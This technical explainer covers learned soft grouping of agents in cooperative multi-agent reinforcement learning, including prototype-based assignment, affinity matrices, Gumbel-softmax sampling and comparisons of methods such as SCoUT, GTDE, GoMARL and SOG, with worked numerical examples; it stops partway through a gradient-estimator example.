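# Learned soft grouping of AI agents: prototypes, Gumbel-softmax annealing and the risks of emergent group structure

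## Why agents are grouped and what a soft group is

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. When a team grows to dozens or hundreds of agents, many methods divide it into groups, so that each agent deals mainly with a few others or shares what it learns with agents doing similar work. In learned grouping, the groups are formed during training, along with the agents' behaviour. A soft group allows partial membership, so an agent might belong 70 per cent to one group and 30 per cent to another. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to 100 agents with learned soft groups that influence who sends messages to whom.

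An overseer who checks AI agents one at a time, or by the teams their designer assigned, can miss coordination within groups that nobody specified. Findings about such groups may not carry over between small trained networks and agents built on large language models, because the two kinds of system form groups differently. Methods that learn roles mostly assume compact states and actions, as *ExRole* (2026) notes, whereas teams of language models commonly start with roles written into their prompts.

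### A team with one reward

The standard model of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains. At each time step, all the agents act at once and the state of the world changes. Each agent then gets its own partial observation of the new state, and the team gets a single number, the joint reward. This shared reward makes the problem cooperative. The agents aim to maximise the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ just below one that makes later rewards count for less.

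An agent may see very little of its environment. In Pursuit, one of SCoUT's two test games, pursuers on a grid chase randomly moving evaders, and they can catch an evader in open space only by standing on all four sides of it. With 100 pursuers, the grid has 60 × 60 cells. Each pursuer sees a 7 × 7 patch around itself, or 49 of the 3,600 cells, so it may not see any of the three partners it needs.

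An agent's policy is the rule that turns its history of observations and actions into its next action, often by giving each action a probability. In actor-critic methods such as SCoUT, one network (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) predicts future reward. Training compares the critic's prediction with a revised estimate made after the agents act. Suppose the critic predicts 10, the team then collects a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 12 from the new situation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the revised estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. This is 2.88 higher than the original prediction, so the update makes the actions just taken more likely. A negative difference would make them less likely.

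Centralised training with decentralised execution lets agents learn with information they will not have once trained. During training, the critic can use the global state and every agent's actions. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only what it observes and receives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for cooperative teams, though Amato knows of no formal definition and takes it to cover the use in training of any information or coordination that is missing at execution. SCoUT forms its groups only during training and discards the component that forms them before use. The finished agents no longer compute the groups but keep the communication habits they learned through them.

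### How fast the possibilities grow

An agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and three steps to play has 2^(2^3) = 256 deterministic policies, by Amato's count. A team of four such agents has about 4.3 billion joint policies, and a team of ten has about 1.2 × 10^24. Finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential work in the worst case.

The number of possible message graphs also grows rapidly with the number of agents. Each of N agents can write to each of the N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1) directed links. In any step, each link is either in use or idle, so there are 2^(N(N−1)) possible message graphs per step. The last column below counts the ways to divide the same agents into non-overlapping groups.

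| Agents (N) | Directed links | Possible message graphs | Ways to divide into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 | 15 |
| 10 | 90 | about 1.24 × 10^27 | 115,975 |

For 100 agents, the number of possible message graphs has 2,981 digits. The formula overstates the choices SCoUT's agents face, because each agent addresses at most one recipient per step. If an agent can stay silent or write to one other, the count falls to N^N, which is 256 for four agents and ten billion for ten. Even with ten agents, that is too many to try one by one, and the choices depend on each other because a message's value depends on what else its recipient receives. Letting every agent write to every other removes the choice, but with 100 agents it means 9,900 messages per step, and Vora and colleagues point out that much of this communication is irrelevant to its recipients.

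Finding the best way to divide a team into groups is also hard, because the number of possible divisions grows quickly with team size. Four agents can be divided in 15 ways: everyone together (1), three against one (4), two pairs (3), one pair and two loners (6), or everyone alone (1). These totals are called the Bell numbers. For fifteen agents the total is about 1.38 billion, according to OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*. This fits the remark in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998) that listing every division is practical only below 15 agents or so. The number grows quickly even if all the groups must be pairs. Hu (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Agent Grouping in Cooperative Systems*, notes that n items can be paired in (n − 1)!! ways, the product of the odd numbers up to n − 1. That is 945 ways for ten items and about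 655 million for twenty (Hu's figure of 3.7 billion for twenty is wrong).

Exact algorithms avoid listing every way to group the agents, but the dynamic-programming methods that *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) describes still take time proportional to 3^n for n agents. 3^n is 59,049 for ten agents and about 5 × 10^47 for a hundred. These methods also need a value for every possible group, which a team that is still learning does not have.

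Learned grouping adjusts scores gradually instead of searching through the possible divisions. The designer fixes a small number of groups, M, and each agent gets M scores, one for each group. In SCoUT's largest Battle game, a fight between two teams of 100, each learning agent has ten scores, so 1,000 numbers determine the whole division, and training can shift them a little at a time. The resulting division is not guaranteed to be the best one.

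Grouping also offers a compromise between one network for all agents and a separate network for each, because agents can share within their group. Many methods use a single network to keep training manageable, but *LDSA* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes that in a football simulation this can make every player run for the ball. Separate networks would allow variety, but training would take more computation and agents would no longer learn from each other's experience. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) compares the situation to Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. One worker's routine cannot cover them all, but training every worker from scratch would be wasteful when several do the same job.

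### Communication groups, roles and coalitions

These two motives lead to different kinds of group, and the literature often runs them together with a third, the coalition.

A *communication group* is a set of agents that talk mainly to each other. SCoUT forms groups of this kind. Its training moves two agents toward the same group when messages between them have a high estimated usefulness, which is learned, whether or not the agents behave alike.

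A *role* is a pattern of behaviour, often specialised in some task, and agents with similar roles act in similar ways. In one of ROMA's battles, the agent with the most health moves towards the enemy to draw fire away from injured teammates. Roles shift during the fight as positions and injuries change. LDSA calls its groups subtasks, and each agent picks one at every step. All agents on the same subtask use the same policy, so an LDSA group is effectively a role. Unlike SCoUT's agents, LDSA's keep choosing their groups after training ends.

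Agents that behave alike or exchange messages are not necessarily working together. *GRDC* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both cases with combat units from the game StarCraft II. In one example, Zealot 1 exchanges messages only with Zealot 3 and counts on its support, but Zealot 3 is also in touch with two others and cooperates with them instead, so Zealot 1's attack fails. In the other, two Zealots act alike without collaborating, and a method that sorts units by behaviour wrongly gives them the same role. *R3DM* (2025) raises a related objection to methods that infer roles from past behaviour. In its example, such methods fail to spread two firefighting drones out effectively. *R3DM* instead ties a role to the behaviour it should lead to.

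After drawing these distinctions, Gao and colleagues merge two of the categories again. GRDC infers each agent's role from its own history and its visible neighbours, then allows messages only between agents with the same role. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats this as an established design, in which agents communicate within groups that share "a common role or objective". The rationale is that agents doing similar jobs hold information relevant to each other. This argument is weaker when jobs are complementary, because agents with different roles, such as a scout and the attacker it guides, also have good reason to communicate.

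In this report, a *coalition* is a set of agents whose interests align, so that they gain more by acting together than apart. The formal terms come from game theory. *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) defines v(C) as the value that the members of a set C can generate by cooperating. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, define a coalition structure as a division of all the agents into non-overlapping coalitions and look for the structure with the highest total value. This is a planner's problem, and it does not consider whether any agent would prefer a different coalition. Stability takes the agents' own interests into account. Moslemi and Lee (2025), in *Learning Bilateral Team Formation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the idea from the theory of matching markets,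 where a matching is stable when no agent has an incentive to leave it for another partner. This vocabulary applies only partly to their agents, which all work for the same return and whose "preferences" are attention scores inside a network.

The learned methods compared here produce communication groups (SCoUT), roles (LDSA and ROMA) or both at once (GRDC). They do not produce coalitions in the sense of subsets with their own shared interests, because all agents share a single team reward. Vora and colleagues use "coalitions" to mean pursuers that coordinate locally as they close in on an evader. The Pursuit game credits a capture to the pursuers that made it, but their stated objective is the return of the whole team.

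### Hard and soft assignment

A hard assignment puts each agent in exactly one group. A soft assignment gives each agent a list of weights, one per group, that sum to one. The example below shows both kinds for four agents and two groups. The hard version assigns each agent to the group with its largest soft weight.

| Agent | Soft, group 1 | Soft, group 2 | Hard, group 1 | Hard, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
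| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Call the two soft columns Y, a table with N rows and M columns. SCoUT turns it into an N × N affinity matrix, G = YYᵀ (Y times its own transpose), which states how strongly each pair of agents shares a group. To get the entry for two agents, multiply their weights group by group and add. For A and B that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For A and D it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The whole matrix is:

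| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

For two different agents, the entry is the probability that they land in the same group if each draws its group independently according to its weights. The hard columns would give 1 for the pairs A–B and C–D and 0 for every other pair, which wouldn't show that C is closer to the first group than D is.

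Affinity differs from similarity because it also depends on how strongly each agent belongs to a group. C has a higher affinity with D (0.66) than with itself (0.58) because D puts more weight on the group they share. An agent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has an affinity of 0.5 with every agent, including one with identical weights. If all the agents are evenly split like this, every entry in the matrix is the same, so it can't help them choose whom to write to.

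### Why a hard choice blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn using gradients. For each adjustable number in the network, training calculates how a slight increase would change the objective, then moves the number in the direction that improves it. This requires small changes to have small effects, which isn't the case with a hard assignment.

Agent C's weights come from raw scores, called logits, through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Logits of 0 for group 1 and 0.85 for group 2 give weights of 0.30 and 0.70. Raising the first logit to 0.1 increases C's weight in group 1 from 0.30 to 0.32 and its affinity with A from 0.34 to 0.36. Whatever depends on the affinity also shifts slightly, so the gradient indicates whether the change helps. Under the hard rule, C is in group 2 both before and after the change. The slope is zero until the first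 logit reaches 0.85, where C jumps to group 1 and the slope does not exist, so the gradient never indicates which way to move the logit.

LDSA cannot rely on blended weights alone, because each agent follows the policy of one subtask at a time. Yang and colleagues note that sampling a subtask directly from the probabilities is not differentiable. The trial-and-error rule that trains the actors could also train this choice, since it needs only the choice's probability and a measure of how well things turned out. But when a hundred agents choose at once, one team reward carries little information about any single choice, so the estimates become noisy. SCoUT, LDSA and GRDC all use the Gumbel-softmax, which makes a random, nearly discrete choice through which gradients can still pass.

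## How prototypes and other methods assign agents to groups

The Gumbel-softmax draws a group for each agent using the agent's score for every group. SCoUT, LDSA and GRDC compute these scores by comparing a learned vector called a descriptor, which summarises what the agent has seen and done, with a learned vector for each group, called a prototype. The closer an agent's descriptor is to a group's prototype, the higher the agent's score for that group. In other methods, which don't use prototypes, agents pick individual partners, follow a leader, or leave a group in which they contribute little.

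### From an agent's history to group probabilities

SCoUT builds the descriptor from an agent's memory, which consists of 64 numbers. At every time step, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates this memory using the agent's observation and the messages it has just received. The GRU learns how much old information to keep and how much to overwrite, so the memory can still reflect an evader that left the agent's view a moment ago. Every ten steps, a learned projection turns the memory into a grouping descriptor, also 64 numbers long. A separate projection produces the 96-number message that the agent sends. All agents share these networks, so agents with the same history get the same descriptor.

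Each of the M prototypes is also a list of 64 numbers, but it does not depend on what any agent is doing. Training adjusts the prototypes using gradients, as it does a network's weights. Vora and colleagues liken them to the centres in k-means, a standard clustering method. But a k-means centre is the average of the points in its cluster, while training moves a prototype to improve the objective, so the prototype may not be near any agent's descriptor.

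SCoUT compares the two vectors by cosine similarity. It multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, so doubling every number in a descriptor doesn't change it.

Multiplying the cosine by a scale, α, gives the logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Take an agent whose descriptor has cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 with three prototypes, and a scale of 3:

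| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Logit (3 × cosine) | 2.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Exponential of the logit | 14.88 | 1.82 | 0.74 |
| Probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Each group's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all three, 17.44. Group 3 gets 4 per cent even though the descriptor points slightly away from its prototype, because an exponential is never zero. SCoUT adds random noise to the logits to draw the agent's actual weights, then keeps those weights fixed for the next ten steps.

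### What the scale does

The scale controls how strongly a difference in similarity turns into a difference in probability. For the same agent, three scales give very different memberships:

| Scale | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

A larger scale makes the choice clearer but harder to change. The probability of group 1 rises with the first cosine at a rate of α × p × (1 − p), where α is the scale and p is the current probability. That rate is about 0.38 at a scale of 3 and about 0.01 at a scale of 10. An agent that starts with a scale of 10 would therefore get almost no gradient to correct a poor early assignment.

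A small scale also limits how certain an assignment can be. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, a scale of 3 keeps every logit between −3 and 3. Suppose there are eight prototypes at right angles to one another, and an agent's descriptor points exactly along one of them. That prototype's group gets a logit of 3 and the other seven get 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent's probability of belonging to that group is e³ / (e³ + 7), or about 0.74. Spacing the prototypes evenly and as far apart as possible raises this only to 0.81.

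The limit falls as the number of groups grows. With prototypes at right angles to each other, it is 0.91 for three groups, 0.69 for ten and 0.51 for twenty. SCoUT's 100-pursuer game uses twenty groups. Lowering the temperature later in training raises the limit. A larger scale would too, and a scale of 4.9 is enough to reach 0.95 with eight groups. Vora and colleagues describe the scale as learnable but also list it at 3.0, which may be only its starting value.

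### How LDSA and GRDC make the comparison

In LDSA, subtasks take the place of SCoUT's groups. A small network produces a vector for each subtask from the subtask's number alone, and a tanh function keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. Another network, which includes a GRU, turns each agent's history of observations and actions into a vector with the same number of coordinates.

Yang and colleagues start from cosine similarity but omit the division by the vectors' lengths, reasoning that tanh gives all subtask vectors the same range. But vectors with the same range can still differ in length. Suppose the running agent's history vector has length 1.5 and all three subtask vectors have length 2. Each logit is then 1.5 × 2 times the cosine, which gives 2.7, 0.6 and −0.3 as before. If the history vector doubles in length without changing direction, the probability of subtask 1 rises from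 0.85 to 0.98. If the vector for subtask 1 shrinks to length 0.4 instead, its logit falls to 0.54 and subtask 2 becomes the most likely, although its cosine is only 0.2.

Vector lengths in LDSA thus act as scales that can differ between agents and between subtasks. The effect on subtasks may be mild in practice, because LDSA's training also pushes the subtask vectors apart. Vectors confined to a box move apart by moving toward its corners, which are all equally far from the centre.

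LDSA's agents choose a subtask at every step. Frequent switching can make training unstable, so Yang and colleagues penalise changes in an agent's subtask probabilities from one step to the next. An agent draws its subtask at random during training and takes the most likely one afterwards. Two agents with the same history would normally get the same probabilities, even if the task requires them to choose different subtasks. LDSA therefore includes each agent's identity in its observations, so that it can learn to tell such agents apart.

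GRDC adds an agent's surroundings to its descriptor. It encodes the agent's own history as a vector h and does the same for each neighbour, meaning any teammate the agent can see or that can see it. It then combines the neighbours' vectors into a single vector x, using learned attention weights that are larger for more relevant neighbours. The descriptor is h followed by x, and GRDC takes its dot product with each role's prototype. The first part of the prototype is multiplied by h and the rest by x, so each logit is the sum of a score for behaviour and a score for surroundings.

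This sum can separate agents that act alike. Suppose two Zealots, A and B, each have behaviour scores of 1.0 for role 1 and 0.8 for role 2. A's neighbours add 0.5 for role 1 and 0.1 for role 2, while B's add 0.1 and 0.9. A's totals are 1.5 and 0.9, so it most likely takes role 1. B's are 1.1 and 1.7, so it most likely takes role 2. Behaviour scores alone would have given them the same probabilities.

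The drawback of this extra information is that an agent needs its neighbours' encoded histories before it can work out its own role. Gao and colleagues also state explicitly that GRDC assumes nearby agents are more likely to cooperate.

| | SCoUT | LDSA | GRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the descriptor encodes | Own observations and received messages | Own observations and actions | Own history and that of visible neighbours |
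| What stands for a group | Free learned vector | Vector a network computes from the subtask's number | Free learned vector |
| Comparison | Cosine × scale | Dot product | Dot product |
| How often agents regroup | Every 10 steps | Every step | Every step |
| Grouping after training | No | Yes | Yes |

Regrouping less often gives a group time to act together. In a 500-step game of Pursuit, SCoUT's agents regroup 50 times rather than at every step. Vora and colleagues note that short intervals cause needless reshuffling, while long ones leave agents in outdated groups when the situation changes quickly.

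An outside observer can also use prototypes. *MR-TGN* (Brammanayagam and Muniraj, 2026) matches simulated aircraft to learned role prototypes to predict their teams' intentions. It scores roles from each aircraft's recent changes in motion and infers team membership in a separate step. This separation matters because a striker and its decoy fly very differently on the same mission, so a model that grouped aircraft by similar behaviour would put them on different teams.

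### Choosing partners one by one

Similarity and proximity can both be poor guides to which agents should work together. *GTDE* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) gives the example of two buttons, far apart, that agents must press at the same moment. The best pair is the agent nearest each button, although these two may be far from each other and see completely different things. GTDE therefore gives each agent its own list of partners instead of using prototypes or shared groups.

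At each step of training, GTDE uses a network that takes an agent's observation history and outputs a separate link probability for every agent in the population. GTDE then makes a yes-or-no draw for each link, using a two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax. An agent's group is itself plus every agent it links to, so groups can be any size from one agent to the whole team. Links have a direction, so agent 1 may use agent 2's information even if agent 2 doesn't use agent 1's. The critic evaluates each agent's actions using the combined histories of its group, and GTDE drops the links once training ends.

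In Gather, a game where 495 agents compete for food, GTDE earned on average 382 per cent more reward than agents trained only on their own observations. The standard alternative, a critic that sees every agent's observations, needed too much memory to train. Choosing the right partners accounts for only part of this gain. GTDE earned 18.2 per cent more than a version with random links, 11.6 per cent more than one that linked all agents and 10.1 per cent more than one with fixed links. By these figures, random links would have earned about four times as much as no links.

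In StarCraft battles with 20 Protoss units a side, GTDE won 38.8 per cent of games, compared with 26.6 per cent for a conventional critic that uses information from every agent. But a version of GTDE that linked all the agents won 39.1 per cent, so here too the improvement seems to come from how GTDE combines information rather than from the learned links. With the learned links, GTDE won about as often while each agent used information from an average of 4.9 agents instead of 20. In Gather, the average was 104 out of 495.

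GTDE's flexibility requires a network whose output grows with the population. For 495 agents, it must produce 245,025 link probabilities per step. SCoUT's rule for Battle would give 495 agents 22 groups, which would require 10,890 scores. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that agents added later to GTDE can link to existing agents but not to each other.

### Moving out agents that contribute little

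GoMARL (2023) groups agents according to how much each one matters to its group's success. It applies to value-based methods, in which each agent estimates the future reward of every possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A mixing network usually combines the agents' estimates directly into one value for the whole team. GoMARL first combines them into a value for each group, then combines the group values into the team value.

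*Automatic Grouping for Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, He and colleagues) starts with all agents in one group. A small network for each agent produces the weights applied to its estimate in the group value, and a penalty during training pushes these weights towards zero unless they are useful. At regular intervals, any agent whose weight is below 70 per cent of its group's average moves to the next group, or to a new one if it is already in the last.

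Suppose four agents have weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their average is 0.75, which puts the cut-off at 0.525, so the agent with 0.3 has to leave. The remaining three average 0.9, which raises the cut-off to 0.63, so they stay together. The reasoning is that an agent whose actions barely affect its group's value probably belongs elsewhere. An agent can therefore be moved even if it behaves like the others in its group.

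GoMARL did about as well as the strongest conventional method on two of six hard StarCraft maps and better on the other four. It was also the only method tested to earn more than half of the available scoring reward in all three football scenarios. One of its groupings is easy to interpret. On a map where six Zealots face 24 weaker enemies, two agents formed a group that drew most of the enemies away and died doing so, while the other four fought together.

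Comparisons with simpler groupings were more mixed. On one map with two types of unit, GoMARL grouped the agents exactly by type by the end of training and did about as well as when Zang and colleagues imposed that grouping from the start. On another map, its learned groups did better than grouping by type. Training runs on the same map could end with different groups, and even different numbers of groups.

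GoMARL does not fix the number of groups in advance, but it relies on a threshold that Zang and colleagues chose by experiment. It also doesn't work with methods that learn a policy directly, such as SCoUT, because they have no mixing weights to inspect. Moslemi and Lee point out that its population of agents is fixed.

### Conductors and two-sided matching

*Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (SOG; Shao, Lou and colleagues, 2022) addresses changing team sizes by giving each group a temporary leader, called a conductor. The agents elect conductors every few steps, and each conductor invites all the agents it can see. An agent with several invitations picks one at random, and an agent with none works alone. Followers send short messages to their conductor, which averages them and sends the result back to the whole group. These groups keep forming after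 training, unlike those in SCoUT and GTDE.

Shao and colleagues tried three ways of electing conductors:

- **Random election.** Each agent becomes a conductor with a preset probability, independently of the others. This needs no central control, but the number of groups varies by chance. With six agents and a probability of one third, there are two conductors on average, but about 9 per cent of the time there are none and everyone works alone.
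- **Diverse election.** A determinantal point process, a random selection method that avoids picking similar items, chooses the conductors. For two agents whose features have a cosine of c, the chance of electing exactly that pair is proportional to 1 − c². A pair with a cosine of 0.9 is therefore about five times less likely than an unrelated pair.
- **Learned election.** A policy that sees the global state chooses conductors, and training rewards choices that increase the team's later return.

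SOG's main result is that it performs well with teams larger than those used in training. In a game about collecting resources, Shao and colleagues trained with two to five agents and tested with six to eight, and SOG clearly outperformed the other methods. On four StarCraft maps, it trained with three to five agents and had the highest win rate with six to eight. However, electing leaders at random did at least as well as learned election in two of the StarCraft tests that changed the agents' starting positions or sight range, so having a leader may matter more than learning which agent to choose.

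The preset number of groups can matter, however. In a hunting game where three predators must catch each prey together, an average of two groups gave a return of 9.90, compared with 7.43 for one group and 7.37 for four. With five or six predators, two groups fit the task, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. SOG also assumes that every message arrives, and both alternatives to random election need a central body to choose the conductors.

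Moslemi and Lee's method divides the agents into two sets and matches several members of one set to each member of the other, using learned attention scores as each side's preferences. In SOG, by contrast, a follower cannot prefer one conductor over another, and a conductor cannot choose its followers. One of Moslemi and Lee's examples is a rescue team of ground robots and drones. A ground robot may need a drone with a good camera, while a drone may need a partner with a fast radio link, and each side is still learning what it needs.

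Suppose a system pairs ground robot G1 with drone D2, and G2 with D1. If G1 and D1 would both rather be paired with each other, the matching is unstable. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the classic procedure for producing a stable matching. Each member of one side proposes to its favourite, and each member of the other side keeps its best offer so far and turns down the rest. Those turned down keep proposing to their next choice until none of them has anyone left to ask.

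Moslemi and Lee found that policies trained with stable matching coped better with unfamiliar teams than policies trained with unstable matching. Stability probably helps because agents change partners less often and can learn from a steadier situation. However, the matching needs central coordination even after training. The number of agents can vary up to a maximum set beforehand.

### Splitting and merging groups

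Groups can also change depending on how much their members' behaviour varies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (Nooshi and He, 2025) applies this idea to agents that move shared bikes around Manhattan. In its method, HAG-PS, large groups share a network that processes the state of the city, and smaller groups within them share a network that chooses actions.

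After each episode, HAG-PS uses a recurrent network to summarise each agent's recent states, actions and rewards as a vector. It then measures how far each agent's vector is from the average for its small group. If the typical distance is above a threshold and the group is large enough, k-means splits it in two, and both new groups start with the old group's network. If the averages of two small groups within the same large group are close enough, the groups merge and keep the larger one's network.

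The distances compare what agents recently did and experienced, not their policies directly. Two agents with identical policies could end up in different groups because one works near a busy station and the other in a quiet district. That may be useful for bike sharing, where location matters, but it means a split does not prove that the agents have learned different strategies.

HAG-PS regroups agents more often when members of the same group become less alike. It waits eight episodes between regroupings when the average difference within groups is at its target level, and two when that difference reaches 0.5. Nooshi and He allow waits of up to 64 episodes, but with the settings they report, their formula never gives more than nine, even when all members of each group are identical.

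In a simulation based on 1.2 million real trips, HAG-PS met 77.2 per cent of requests for bikes. The best competing method, which also regroups agents during training, met 69.1 per cent. One network shared by all agents met 43.8 per cent, and a separate network for each agent met 51.2 per cent, which supports grouping as a compromise between the two. Splitting and merging groups explains little of HAG-PS's lead over the best competing method, because HAG-PS still met 75.1 per cent of requests without it. The results cover one month in one city and include no measure of variation between runs.

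### What prototypes fix in advance

A system with M prototypes can have at most M groups. It may use fewer, since the comparison doesn't guarantee that every prototype is chosen, and GRDC deletes prototypes that too few agents use. But if a task needs more groups than there are prototypes, some groups will have to share a prototype. The designer therefore has to guess the right number of prototypes before training starts.

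SCoUT bases this guess on knowledge of each game. In Battle, M is the square root of the number of agents, rounded down, so 100 agents have ten groups. In Pursuit, M is half the number of evaders. The test games always have five pursuers for every two evaders, so groups average five pursuers at every scale, one more than the four needed to capture an evader in open space.

The number of groups, M, matters more in some games than in others. Vora and colleagues tried four values of M with four values of K in a Battle game with 64 agents a side. Four groups gave the worst returns whatever the value of K, and eight groups with K = 10 gave the best. That combination also gave the best returns in Pursuit with 40 pursuers, but very different settings did well there too. Four groups with K = 10 returned 10.13, and twelve groups with K = 20 returned 10.08. Each sweep took about four days, so they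 did not run one for the larger games.

Prototypes also fix a single notion of similarity. The network must learn to give the two agents at the distant buttons similar descriptors if they are to share a group, even though they see different things. Training can achieve this if it rewards the right pairings, as SCoUT's does, but the relationship can then be represented only by shared group membership. SCoUT's affinity matrix is symmetric, so unlike GTDE's one-way links, it cannot represent that a scout should report to an attacker who has nothing to tell the scout.

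The alternatives leave more to training, but each still fixes something in advance. GTDE learns the size of each group but ties its network to a particular list of agents. GoMARL learns the number of groups but needs its 70 per cent rule. SOG needs an election probability, and HAG-PS limits the number of groups at both levels.

Prototypes can group new agents without adding parameters to the grouping step. A new agent computes a descriptor with the shared network and compares it with the existing prototypes. SCoUT cannot take full advantage of this, because the part of its policy that chooses a recipient has one output for each agent in the original team.

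## Drawing a group at random while keeping the gradient

In the earlier example, the softmax gave an agent probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.04 for its three groups. SCoUT, LDSA and GRDC add random noise to the scores instead of passing these probabilities directly to the rest of the system, so this agent usually leans towards group 1 but sometimes towards one of the others.

Because of the noise, an agent sometimes joins a group other than its top-scoring one, which provides evidence during training of how the team performs with the agent in that group. Each agent draws its own noise, so agents with identical probabilities can land in different groups.

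LDSA also needs a definite choice. It runs each agent's history through the policies of all four subtasks, then multiplies the results by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen subtask and 0s elsewhere. Only the chosen policy affects the agent's action, so only that policy learns from what happens next. If LDSA weighted the policies by probability instead, all four would learn from every agent and would be less able to specialise. Blending can also produce poor actions. For example, an agent assigned half to each of two distant buttons might end up between them without pressing either.

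When groups are sampled, training can only estimate the gradient. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) write the exact gradient as a sum over all the options, with the outcome under each option multiplied by the slope of that option's probability. The sum needs only three outcomes for one agent with three groups, but a hundred agents with ten groups each have 10^100 joint assignments, too many for any system to compute.

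### The Gumbel-max trick

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. Each draw is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The draws average about 0.58, with a standard deviation of about 1.28. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make a random choice with this noise by adding a separate draw to each logit and taking the option with the largest total. Each option is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

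To see why, we can turn the noisy score ℓ + ε of a group with logit ℓ and noise ε into a waiting time e^−(ℓ+ε), so that the largest score has the shortest wait. Since ε = −log(−log u), the factor e^−ε equals −log u, which is an exponential waiting time with an average of 1. Multiplying it by e^−ℓ gives an exponential waiting time with rate r = e^ℓ.

Group 1 now wins if it arrives first. The density of its arrival at time t is r₁e^(−r₁t), and the chance that neither group 2 nor group 3 has arrived by then is e^(−r₂t) × e^(−r₃t). Multiplying these and integrating over all t gives r₁ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃), which is the softmax. In the example, the rates are 14.88, 1.82 and 0.74, so group 1 wins with probability 14.88 / 17.44, or 0.85.

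Suppose the agent's three random numbers are 0.26, 0.86 and 0.51, which give noise of about −0.3, 1.9 and 0.4. Group 2 starts 2.1 behind group 1 but gets 2.2 more noise, so it wins, 2.5 to 2.4.

### From the largest score to a soft sample

Taking the largest score is a hard choice, so it blocks the gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) replaces that step with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature, τ. For a given draw of noise, a small change in a logit then produces a small change in the sample, so gradients can pass through the sample. Another team independently discovered the same distribution and called it the concrete distribution.

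| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Noise | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Noisy score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Sample at τ = 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Sample at τ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sample at τ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Sample at τ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The sample favours group 2 at every temperature, though at τ = 10 rounding hides its lead. Temperature changes how close a sample is to one-hot but not which group wins, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Over many draws, each group wins with its softmax probability at temperature 1, so group 1 wins 85 per cent of the time whether τ is 10 or 0.5. A low temperature doesn't guarantee a clear choice. When two noisy scores are as close as 2.4 and 2.5, even τ = 0.1 leaves more than a quarter of the weight on the lower-scoring group.

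This result depends on adding the noise before dividing by τ, as SCoUT does. If a system divided the logits by τ before adding the noise, a high temperature would make the winner more random. At τ = 10, the three groups would win with probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

### Three ways to estimate the gradient

Gradient estimators differ in bias and variance. A biased estimator is wrong on average, however many samples it uses. A high-variance estimator gives widely spread estimates, even if they are right on average, so training has to average many of them or take small steps.

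A small example allows a comparison with the exact answer. Suppose the team earns 10 if the agent joins group 1, 12 if it joins group 2 and 8 if it joins group 3, which gives an expected reward of 10.12. The probability of group 2 is 0.104, so raising its logit increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.104 × (12 − 10.12), or 0.196.

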